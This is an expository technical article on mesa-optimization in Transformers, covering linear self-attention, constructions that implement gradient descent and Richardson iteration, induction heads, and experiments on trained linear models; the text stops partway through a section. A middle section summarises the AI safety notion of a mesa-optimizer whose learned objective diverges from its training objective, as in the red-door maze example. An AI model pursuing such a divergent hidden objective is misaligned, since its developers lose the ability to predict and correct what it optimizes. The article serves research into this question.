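# Mesa-optimization in Transformers: the evidence from linear self-attention models

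## Background: attention, least squares and the idea of a learned optimizer

Mesa-optimization in Transformers is the hypothesis that a trained Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, can run an optimization algorithm on the data in its input. The hypothesis is about what algorithm a Transformer runs during in-context learning, when its predictions improve from examples in its input with no change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then stops after "chien". A language model can supply "dog".

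von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the algorithm is gradient descent, the method that engineers use to train the network in the first place. On this view the network fits a second, much smaller model to the examples in the prompt, improves it a little in each layer, and uses it to answer. They worked the idea out for very small networks, for a simplified form of attention and for linear regression, where every candidate algorithm has a known formula. They expected the result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in full-size Transformers.

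### Tokens, layers and attention

A Transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a vector. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. In the regression experiments, a token is a list of numbers, such as an input followed by its target.

Each layer of the network computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to the incoming vector, an arrangement known as a residual connection. A token's vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting value and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a communication channel between layers. The running sum also suits iterative algorithms, since one layer can correct a number that an earlier layer left in the vector.

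Attention layers move information between tokens. (The other common type of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token separately.) From each token's vector $e_i$ an attention layer computes three more vectors by matrix multiplication: a key $k_i = W_K e_i$, a query $q_i = W_Q e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$. The key works like an address, the value like the content stored there, and the query like a request. The update to token $j$ is

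$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j)}{\sum_l \exp(k_l \cdot q_j)},$$

where $P$ is one more trained matrix. The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so token $j$ receives an average of the values, dominated by the tokens whose keys best match its query. A layer usually contains several such units, called heads, and adds up their results. In models that predict sequences, a causal mask limits the sum to token $j$ and the tokens before it.

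Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i (k_i \cdot q_j)\, v_i \;=\; e_j + P \Big( \sum_i v_i k_i^\top \Big) q_j .$$

Despite its name, the layer is cubic in its input, because it multiplies three linear functions of the tokens together. This lets it form products such as a target times an input. The right-hand version of the formula matters most for what follows. The sum in brackets is a matrix that the layer builds from the tokens in the prompt and then applies to the query, so it is in effect a small linear model. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, identify this matrix with what neural network researchers of the early 1990s called fast weights, which change with every new token while the slow weights $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ stay fixed after training.

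At most $d$ keys with $d$ components can be mutually perpendicular, so without the softmax, stored associations start to interfere with one another once the layer holds more than $d$ of them. With the softmax, the layer can pick a single item out of a much larger set. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, note that the basic linear Transformer performs far worse in practice than the standard one. A finding about linear self-attention therefore needs separate support before anyone applies it to a language model.

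### Least squares and gradient descent

In linear regression the data are $N$ pairs, each with an input vector $x_i$ of $d$ components and a target number $y_i$. A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x_i$. The squared-error loss measures how far off it is:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent starts from some $w$, often zero, and moves repeatedly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. One step with learning rate $\eta$ is

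$$w' = w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

Each example shifts the weights along its own input, in proportion to the current error on that example. After one gradient step from zero weights, the prediction for a new input $x_\star$ is $\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_\star)$. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this has the form of attention, with the new input as the query, the old inputs as keys and the targets as values. It has no softmax, which is why so much of the research starts from linear attention.

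Gradient descent creeps toward the best linear model, but a formula gives it directly. Least squares is the linear model with the smallest squared error on the data:

$$w_{\mathrm{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the targets. With fewer than $d$ examples the inverse does not exist and many models fit perfectly; the usual convention is to take the one with the smallest weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors and so discourages large coefficients:

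$$w_{\mathrm{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Suppose the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the best possible predictions on average. Experimenters often draw their tasks from such distributions, so they know the best score a network could get. But any network trained well enough will end up close to the ridge predictions, whatever it does internally, so agreement on outputs alone is weak evidence about the algorithm.

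How many steps gradient descent needs depends on the condition number,

$$\kappa = \frac{B}{\alpha},$$

where $B$ and $\alpha$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $X^\top X / N$, in other words the curvature of the loss in its steepest and flattest directions. With learning rate $1/B$, each step multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. If $\kappa = 1$, one step finishes the job. If $\kappa = 100$, the guarantee requires about 230 steps for a tenfold reduction, and a Transformer with a dozen layers and one step per layer has nothing like that many. Preconditioning is the standard remedy: it transforms the problem so that the curvature is similar in all directions and gradient descent needs fewer steps. In the ideal case, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $X^\top X/N$ reaches the least-squares answer in one step.

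Fast weights have a place in this picture too. Irie and Gershman list, for each of a family of attention-like layers, the loss on which its update is a gradient step. Plain linear attention adds $v k^\top$ to its matrix $W$ for every token, which is a step on the loss $-v^\top W k$. That loss rewards agreement between $Wk$ and $v$ without limit and takes no account of what $W$ already stores. Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting update from 1960:

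$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(v - W k)\,k^\top .$$

This is a gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Wk \rVert^2$, so a layer of this kind does regression by design. It is harder to tell whether ordinary training leads a Transformer to do regression when its layers weren't built for it.

### Induction heads

A rival account explains in-context learning through induction heads, which involve no regression. An induction head is a two-layer attention circuit that finds an earlier match to the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". A head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "sat" also contains information about "cat". A head in a later layer matches the current token, "cat", to that information and copies "sat" into the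 prediction. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found these heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even ones that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and make the attended token more likely as the next output.

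They also suggested that such heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, produce most in-context learning in large models. The case is strong for small attention-only models, where removing the heads removes much of the in-context learning. For large models they relied mainly on timing, since the heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger networks. Silencing every induction head reduced language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while silencing as many randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel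 and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified two-layer model that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

This all concerns discrete tokens, where lookup is often enough. Numerical data almost never contain an exact match, so a network has to interpolate. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the two accounts are compatible and that an induction head could be a special case of gradient descent on the prompt.

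### Optimizers, base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The word "mesa-optimization" comes from AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, strategies or similar for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it.

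The base optimizer is the training procedure that sets the network's weights, and the base objective is the criterion it uses. Training may produce a network that itself performs optimization when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" that serves as the opposite of "meta", and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, the agent may head for red objects instead.

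Olsson and colleagues said in 2022 that in-context learning would be an obvious way for this kind of hidden optimization to happen. Von Oswald and colleagues later described their trained networks as a possible example of mesa-optimization. The mesa-objective in these networks is the squared error on the data in the prompt, although researchers dispute whether that satisfies the 2019 definition.

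### Two ways of training

The evidence can be grouped by how the experimenters trained their networks. In regression training, the network trains directly on prompts made of input-output pairs and a query, so the loss rewards in-context learning. In most of their experiments, von Oswald and colleagues built each prompt from a new linear function with random Gaussian weights. They drew ten inputs of ten components each and computed the targets without noise. Each example took one token, which held the input and its target side by side. The query token held a new input with a zero in place of the target, and the loss counted only the error in predicting that target. Since no function came up twice, the network could not succeed by memorizing answers. It is therefore unsurprising that such a network learns regression, but the experiments can reveal which method it uses.

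Developers train language models by next-token training, in which the model learns to predict each element of a sequence from those before it. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, uses this training on simple synthetic sequences. The elements are not labelled as inputs or targets, and there is no separate query. If the network runs a regression algorithm, it must first copy neighbouring elements into one token so that an input and its target sit together, a step called token binding. The early head in an induction circuit does much the same copying.

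Olsson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of in-context learning that roughly match this divide. The first is picking up a particular task from a few examples. The second is the general fall in a model's loss as the context gets longer, which they measure by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Regression training isolates the first meaning and allows very exact analysis, but the networks it produces aren't used for anything else. Next-token training is closer to how real language models are trained, but much harder to analyse.

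### From fast weights to mesa-optimization

The main ingredient is older than the Transformer. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a slow network that learns by gradient descent to change the weights of a fast network at every time step. In one version, each weight change is the product of two outputs of the slow network, the same form as $v k^\top$ in linear attention. In a test of a simpler version, the system had to remember which of three parking slots held a car while irrelevant signals came in. It learned to do so within 6,000 time steps and kept the answer in the fast weights. Later papers usually cite the journal article, *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992). In February 2021, Schlag and colleagues showed that linear self-attention is the same as this fast-weight computation, apart from normalization.

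Garg and colleagues introduced the experimental template in August 2022. They trained a standard 12-layer Transformer, with softmax attention and MLPs, on prompts of alternating inputs and targets from random linear functions in 20 dimensions, and scored its prediction after every example. The network's normalized squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, which is enough for least squares to be exact, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization could not explain this accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did about as well, though its best training match would have given an error near 0.5.

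So the network had learned some general procedure for linear regression, but its scores were not enough to determine which one. The remaining error at 20 examples may point to an iterative method that stops early. Such a method would leave an error when the condition number is high, and the condition number tends to be highest when there are as many random examples as dimensions. Other approximate methods could leave a similar error.

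Two groups took up that question in parallel. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues posted *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* in November 2022, and von Oswald's group posted *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* on 15 December 2022. Both papers studied models trained on regression problems. Von Oswald's group turned to next-token training in 2023 with *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. The original abstract hypothesized that Transformers owe their strong performance to an "architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". It also introduced the mesa-layer, an attention layer designed to solve a ridge regression problem exactly at every position. When the group rewrote the paper in 2024, they replaced the hypothesis about performance in the abstract with a narrower finding that, on synthetic sequences, next-token training gives rise to a subsidiary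 learning algorithm that adjusts the model as new inputs come in.

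## Evidence by construction: attention weights that perform gradient descent

A Transformer can learn gradient descent only if some setting of its weights implements it. Akyürek and colleagues published one such setting, which builds a gradient step from elementary operations such as moving, multiplying and dividing the numbers in the tokens. According to Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, that network has eight layers with four heads each. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives a construction that performs the same step with only one linear self-attention layer with one head, and it is short enough to check by hand.

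### One layer, one gradient step

Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ of a linear model. An attention layer has no such $w$ to change, since all it can do is add something to each token. The derivation therefore moves the change from the model to the data. After a step $\Delta w$, the error on example $i$ is

$$(w + \Delta w)\cdot x_i - y_i \;=\; w \cdot x_i - (y_i - \Delta w \cdot x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the error of the old model on a shifted target. So one can leave the model alone, subtract $\Delta w \cdot x_i$ from every target, and end up with exactly the loss that the gradient step would have produced. Written out, the amount to subtract from the target of token $j$ is

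$$\Delta w \cdot x_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} (y_i - w\cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

Each term is a number from token $i$ times a dot product between token $i$ and token $j$, and linear self-attention adds up terms of just this kind. With tokens $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$ and starting weights $w_0$, the following matrices do the job:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

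$W_K$ and $W_Q$ erase the target, so the key is $x_i$ and the query is $x_j$. $W_V$ erases the input and replaces the target with the old model's error, $w_0 \cdot x_i - y_i$. The layer then changes every token from $(x_j, y_j)$ to $(x_j,\; y_j - \Delta w \cdot x_j)$ (Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper).

The query token goes through the same update. It starts as $(x_\star, -w_0 \cdot x_\star)$ and ends with $-(w_0 + \Delta w)\cdot x_\star$ in its last slot, so flipping the sign gives the updated model's prediction. If $w_0 = 0$, the last slot starts at zero, as in the regression experiments. Both $w_0$ and $\eta$ are constants in the network's weights, so the base optimizer can tune them to a family of tasks.

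### More layers, and GD++

A second layer with the same matrices takes a second step. Ding and colleagues found the original argument for this unclear and supplied a proof by induction. Take $w_0 = 0$. After $l$ layers, the last slot of token $j$ holds

$$\delta_j^{(l)} = y_j - w^{(l)} \cdot x_j ,$$

the part of the target that the model still misses after $l$ gradient steps. A gradient step depends on the targets only through these leftovers, so the next layer has everything it needs. The query's last slot holds $-w^{(l)} \cdot x_\star$.

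The construction requires that the query not attend to itself, as Ding and colleagues point out. The query's last slot contains a negated prediction, and a layer that included the query among the examples would use that number as a leftover target. This does no harm in the first layer, where the slot is zero, but it makes the prediction wrong from the second layer on.

The inputs don't have to stay fixed either. Putting $I$ in the top-left block of $W_V$, and $-\gamma I$ in the top-left block of $P$, makes the same head also perform

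$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i (x_i \cdot x_j) = (I - \gamma X^\top X)\, x_j .$$

This method, called GD++, turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $X^\top X$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. For small $\gamma$, this shrinks the large eigenvalues by a greater factor than the small ones, so the condition number falls and later steps can be larger. Too large a $\gamma$ is harmful, because an eigenvalue equal to $1/\gamma$ becomes zero and the later layers lose that direction of the data.

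### A worked example

Two examples have inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and targets 1 and 2, and the query is $(1,1)$. The weights $(1,1)$ fit both examples, so the right answer is 2. Gradient descent starts from $w_0 = 0$, and the step size $\eta/N$ is 0.2.

The query's dot products with the two inputs are 1 and 2. The first layer computes $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, multiplies it by 0.2 and subtracts the result from the query's last slot, so the prediction is 1.0. The layer also lowers the first target by $0.2 \times 1 \times 1$, to 0.8, and the second by $0.2 \times 2 \times 4$, to 0.4. A second plain step uses these lowered targets and adds $0.2 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2) = 0.32$ to the prediction, which rises to 1.32.

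Progress is slow because the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second, a condition number of 4. A step size that works well for the steep direction is too small for the flat one. Each layer removes four-fifths of the error in the second weight but only a fifth of the error in the first.

If the first layer also applies GD++ with $\gamma = 0.1$, it multiplies first coordinates by 0.9 and second coordinates by 0.6, so the inputs become $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 1.2)$ and the query becomes $(0.9, 0.6)$. The curvatures are now 0.81 and 1.44, and the condition number is about 1.8. Gradient descent now converges with a step size of 1, which would make it diverge on the original inputs. The second layer adds $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.72 \approx 0.94$ to the prediction, bringing it to about 1.94.

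| | First leftover target | Second leftover target | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Two layers, plain | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.32 |
| Two layers, GD++ in the first | 0.15 | −0.18 | 1.94 |

A single query is a poor test because errors in the two weights can cancel, so the residuals are a better guide. Their squares sum to 0.42 after two plain gradient descent steps and 0.05 with GD++. A plain second step of the best possible size, 0.4, would still leave 0.29, so a larger step alone doesn't explain the improvement.

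With $\gamma = 1/7$ the two curvatures would be equal, and one more step of the right size would give exactly 2. But $\gamma$ is part of the network's weights and is the same for every prompt, so it can't be ideal for each one. The example also shows why the query must not attend to itself. If it did, the second plain step would lower the prediction from 1.0 to 0.92 instead of raising it to 1.32.

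### The next-token version

In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues adapted the construction to sequences $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of vectors in which each element is a fixed matrix times the previous one, plus noise, with a new random matrix for every sequence. The model inside the network is now a matrix $\Phi$ that predicts $s_{t+1}$ as $\Phi s_t$. At position $t$ the sequence has supplied $t-1$ training pairs, and the loss is cumulative:

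$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 .$$

There is one regression problem per position, each with one more pair than the last. The new Proposition 1 takes a gradient step on all of them in a single layer. It assumes tokens with three parts,

$$e_t = (\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}),$$

namely a first prediction from the initial model $\Phi_0$, the current element and the previous one. The last two parts form a training pair, with $s_{t-1}$ as the input and $s_t$ as its target. The matrices are

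$$P W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \eta I & -\eta \Phi_0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second product compares each earlier input $s_{t'-1}$ with the current element $s_t$. The first product computes the initial model's error on the pair, $s_{t'} - \Phi_0 s_{t'-1}$, and adds it to the prediction slot, scaled by the result of that comparison. The causal mask limits the sum to $t' \le t$, so it covers exactly the pairs in $L_t$. The prediction slot therefore holds $(\Phi_0 - \eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0))\, s_t$.

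Because $L_t$ is a sum, not an average, the same $\eta$ produces a larger update later in the sequence. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, with $\Phi_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the fitted coefficient is $0.1 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.2$ at the second element and $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$ at the third, halfway to the true value of 2.

A real input sequence has only $s_t$ in each token, so an earlier layer has to bind tokens together. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also gives weights for this step, for a regression prompt with alternating inputs and targets. Each token carries a code for its position, the query matrix turns that code into the code of the next position, and the layer copies the neighbour's content into the current token. Trained networks also learn to build such combined tokens.

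### Why stacking fails under a causal mask

One layer of the next-token construction takes a true gradient step, but a stack of them doesn't take several. The trouble is easiest to follow with labelled pairs. When all the examples can attend to each other, every leftover $\delta_i$ is the error of one and the same model. Under a causal mask, token $i$ draws only on tokens 1 to $i$, so its leftover is the error of a model fitted to the first $i$ examples. Later tokens then build on these numbers. For position $j$, Ding and colleagues derive

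$$w_j^{(l)} = w_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i \le j} \big(y_i - w_i^{(l-1)} \cdot x_i\big)\, x_i .$$

Gradient descent on the first $j$ examples would have $w_j$ inside the sum, where this formula has $w_i$.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe the stacked algorithm as biased and expect it to be slower than gradient descent. The theorem in Ding and colleagues' paper is harsher. The stack converges quickly, but to the wrong place. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the models satisfy

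$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{y_{j+1} - w_j \cdot x_{j+1}}{\lVert x_{j+1} \rVert^2}\, x_{j+1} .$$

Each new example changes the weights just enough to fit that example exactly, even if this worsens the fit on earlier ones. The worked example avoids this problem because its inputs are perpendicular. Suppose instead that the inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with targets 1 and 2. The first example gives the weights $(1,0)$, and the second moves them to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The model now predicts 1.5 for the first example, although the weights $(1,1)$ would fit both examples perfectly. Adding layers will not fix this error. More examples may not fix it either, because the correction never gets smaller as they accumulate.

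Ding and colleagues ran the constructed layers on prompts with 40 examples in 16 dimensions. The error on new queries kept falling with depth with full attention among the examples, but stayed above 0.1 with the mask. They then trained ordinary 24-layer softmax Transformers on linear regression. The masked networks did worse than the unmasked ones, with an error of 0.19 against 0.0086 when all layers shared one set of weights. When each layer had its own weights, the errors were closer, at 0.016 and 0.0025. The trained masked network with separate weights still reached a much lower error than the constructed masked layers.

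### Transforming the query before the gradient step

The bias comes from unfinished results that pass from one token to another. Proposition 2 of the 2023 paper avoids this by leaving the targets alone until the last layer and working on the current element $s_t$ instead. The ridge regression prediction at position $t$ is

$$\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1} s_{t'}^\top\Big) A^{-1} s_t, \qquad A = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top + \lambda I .$$

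One gradient step of size 1 from zero weights produces the factor in brackets. If earlier layers could replace $s_t$ with $A^{-1} s_t$, a single layer like the one in Proposition 1 would complete the computation.

Linear attention can't invert a matrix, but it can multiply by one, and that is enough to solve $Ax = s$ step by step. Given a guess $x$, the difference $s - Ax$ measures how far the guess is from solving the equation. Richardson iteration adds a fraction of that difference to the guess:

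$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\,(s - Ax).$$

Subtracting the true solution $x^* = A^{-1}s$ from both sides gives

$$x_{\text{new}} - x^* = (I - \alpha A)(x - x^*),$$

so the error shrinks in every direction as long as $\alpha$ is positive and below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$. Starting from $x = \alpha s$, the successive guesses are the partial sums of

$$A^{-1}s = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha A)^k s .$$

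This is the Neumann series, the matrix counterpart of $1/(1-r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \cdots$. (The recurrence printed in the paper leaves out the constant term $\alpha s$, which the derivation requires.)

Only the product $Ax$ needs information from other tokens. A linear attention layer supplies it by using the stored $s_{t'-1}$ as both key and value and the current guess as the query:

$$\sum_{t' \le t} s_{t'-1}\,(s_{t'-1} \cdot x_t).$$

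Token $t$ receives only raw data from other tokens. No token depends on another token's unfinished estimate, so the causal mask introduces no bias. The remaining terms are scaled copies of vectors that the token already has or can carry along, and the paper notes that a network could add them in several ways.

In the worked example, this method gives the same predictions as plain gradient descent. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the first guess for the query $(1,1)$ is $(0.2, 0.2)$. The final layer multiplies it by $\sum_i y_i x_i = (1, 4)$ and predicts 1.0. One Richardson layer changes the guess to $(0.36, 0.24)$, and the prediction becomes 1.32. The two methods also agree at every later step because, with a constant $\alpha$ and no penalty, Proposition 2 is gradient descent with its sums regrouped, which makes it work under a causal mask.

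It also leaves room for faster methods. With the best constant $\alpha$, each layer multiplies the error by $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $A$. For $\kappa = 100$, a tenfold reduction takes about 115 layers. Chebyshev iteration adds a momentum term:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k (s - A x_k) + \beta_k (x_k - x_{k-1}).$$

The token must store both the previous guess and the current one, and each layer has its own $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, but about 15 layers are enough.

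### Guarantees, and constructions with softmax

The 2023 paper shows that the error falls as layers are added but doesn't bound the error of its network for a given depth. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a bound for noisy sequences whose transition matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Its network also runs a form of Richardson iteration. When the network's depth grows like $\log T$, where $T$ is the sequence length, its squared error is at most of order $\log(T)/T$, even for the hardest matrix in the class.

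They also proved that a broad class of one-layer linear networks can't do this. For these networks, the error on the hardest sequence stays above a fixed level however long the sequence is. In regression on independent examples, by contrast, one layer is enough in the limit of long prompts. A one-dimensional sequence $x_t = w x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$ shows why. The spread of the inputs depends on $w$, which the network has to infer, so no step size fixed in training is right for every sequence.

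All of this concerns linear attention. The 2022 paper approximates it with softmax attention by using $e^z \approx 1 + z$ for small $z$. When the scores are small, a softmax layer behaves like a linear one plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can subtract. To handle nonlinear functions, the paper puts an MLP before the attention layer, so that the layer takes its gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs.

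*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) uses the softmax directly. Its regression method predicts from the similarity of the query to each example, where similarity falls off with distance as $e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/2v^2}$. If the attention scores are the exponents in this formula, the softmax returns the matrix of similarities with each row scaled to sum to one, which is the matrix that a preconditioned Richardson iteration needs. The MLPs do the remaining arithmetic within each token. To reach an error of $\epsilon$ on $N$ examples, the network needs a number of layers proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and MLPs of width proportional to $\sqrt{N/\epsilon}$. The standard architecture can therefore run an iterative solver of this family, though the network is elaborate. Each token has eleven slots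 besides the input, five of them for intermediate results, and the prompt begins with a dummy token.

### Different weights and different algorithms

A network can run one of these algorithms with weights that look different from the printed matrices. A linear layer's output depends only on the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and it stays the same if one product is multiplied by a constant and the other is divided by it. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, proved that two single layers that compute the same function must have the same products up to this rescaling, except in special cases such as when both products have rank one. Deeper stacks have more freedom. For layers without residual connections, Henry and colleagues show that one layer can transform its output by any invertible matrix if the next layer undoes it. A mismatch between a deep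 network's weights and a construction is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms differ.

Some constructions don't use gradient descent. For a line with a slope and an intercept, the least-squares slope is the covariance of the inputs and targets divided by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, builds this formula into two linear attention layers. The first subtracts the means, and the second computes the covariance and variance. Layer normalization, a standard component that divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, then performs the division. This works only if the variance is much larger than the other entries, so some of the network's weights must be very large and others close to zero.

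Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this design to output the least-squares answer. In two of them, the divisor in the second layer closely tracked the variance of the inputs, with correlations above 0.96. In the other eight, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.82, yet most of those networks were nearly as accurate. The run he analysed in detail had a squared error of 0.000058, compared with 0.000061 for four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size, so accuracy could hardly distinguish the two methods.

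A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will reach them from a random start rather than settle on another algorithm that predicts equally well. Hagiwara considers it unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent constructions at all. That seems too sceptical for a single linear layer, where the scale factor is the only ambiguity and one can compare the trained matrices with the constructed ones entry by entry. For deeper networks, it fairly describes what the constructions leave open.

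## Evidence from the weights of trained linear models

A single linear attention layer is small enough to compare with the construction weight by weight. Von Oswald's group did this in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, using their standard regression prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions. They trained the layer from five random starts and compared it with the constructed layer, whose only free parameter is the learning rate. They chose the rate that gave gradient descent the lowest loss on 10,000 prompts and did not adjust it to make the two layers look alike.

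### One layer against one gradient step

On another 10,000 prompts, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same average loss, about 0.2. Equal loss proves little, as Hagiwara's networks showed, so the group also compared predictions query by query and found that they were nearly identical. Each prediction is the query times a weight vector that the layer computes from the prompt, so differentiating the prediction with respect to the query recovers that vector. The trained layer's vector and the gradient-descent vector had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they pointed in almost the same direction.

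Two different calculations can still produce the same fitted model, so the weights provide a further check. Each token has eleven entries, ten for the input and one for the target, so $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$ are $11 \times 11$ matrices. After a correction for scale, the first trained product was close to an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero. In the second, only the last diagonal entry mattered, and it sets the learning rate. The construction prescribes these same matrices for $w_0 = 0$.

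Averaging the trained and constructed weights tests whether they match without relying on a visual comparison. The group first corrected for scale by dividing the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying $PW_V$ by the same number. They then averaged both products with the constructed ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two originals. Without the correction, the averaged layer can have a different loss even when the original layers are equivalent. For example, if one layer's $PW_V$ is three times as large as the other's and its $W_K^\top W_Q$ is a third as large, the averaged matrices are 2 and 2/3 times the size of the second layer's. Their product is 4/3 as large, so the averaged layer takes a step that is a third too long.

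The group then tested both layers on inputs drawn from a range up to twice as wide as in training. The curvature of the loss grows with the square of the input size, so at double the range the old learning rate is four times too large relative to the data. Both losses rose steeply and stayed close to each other. The loss of an exact least-squares formula would not have risen this way. The two losses also matched when the group scaled up the true weights, or drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions.

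Finally, they applied the layer repeatedly to its own output, although training had used it only once. Both methods diverged quickly because the best learning rate for a single step is too large for repeated steps. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, both losses fell steadily over 50 steps.

Once the weights agree, the results for wider inputs and repeated steps follow, so they are checks rather than separate evidence. Still, the case for this one model is about as strong as an experiment can make it, because the group wrote down the algorithm, trained the layer, and found the same matrices. The match depends on varied training data. When the group trained repeatedly on the same 128 prompts, the layer did not learn gradient descent, but with several thousand prompts the agreement was already almost perfect.

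### One layer trained on sequences

A year later, von Oswald and colleagues repeated the comparison with next-token training. They generated each sequence with a new random orthogonal matrix, and each element had ten components. The layer had two heads. Its input tokens already contained both the current and the previous element, so it did not have to learn token binding.

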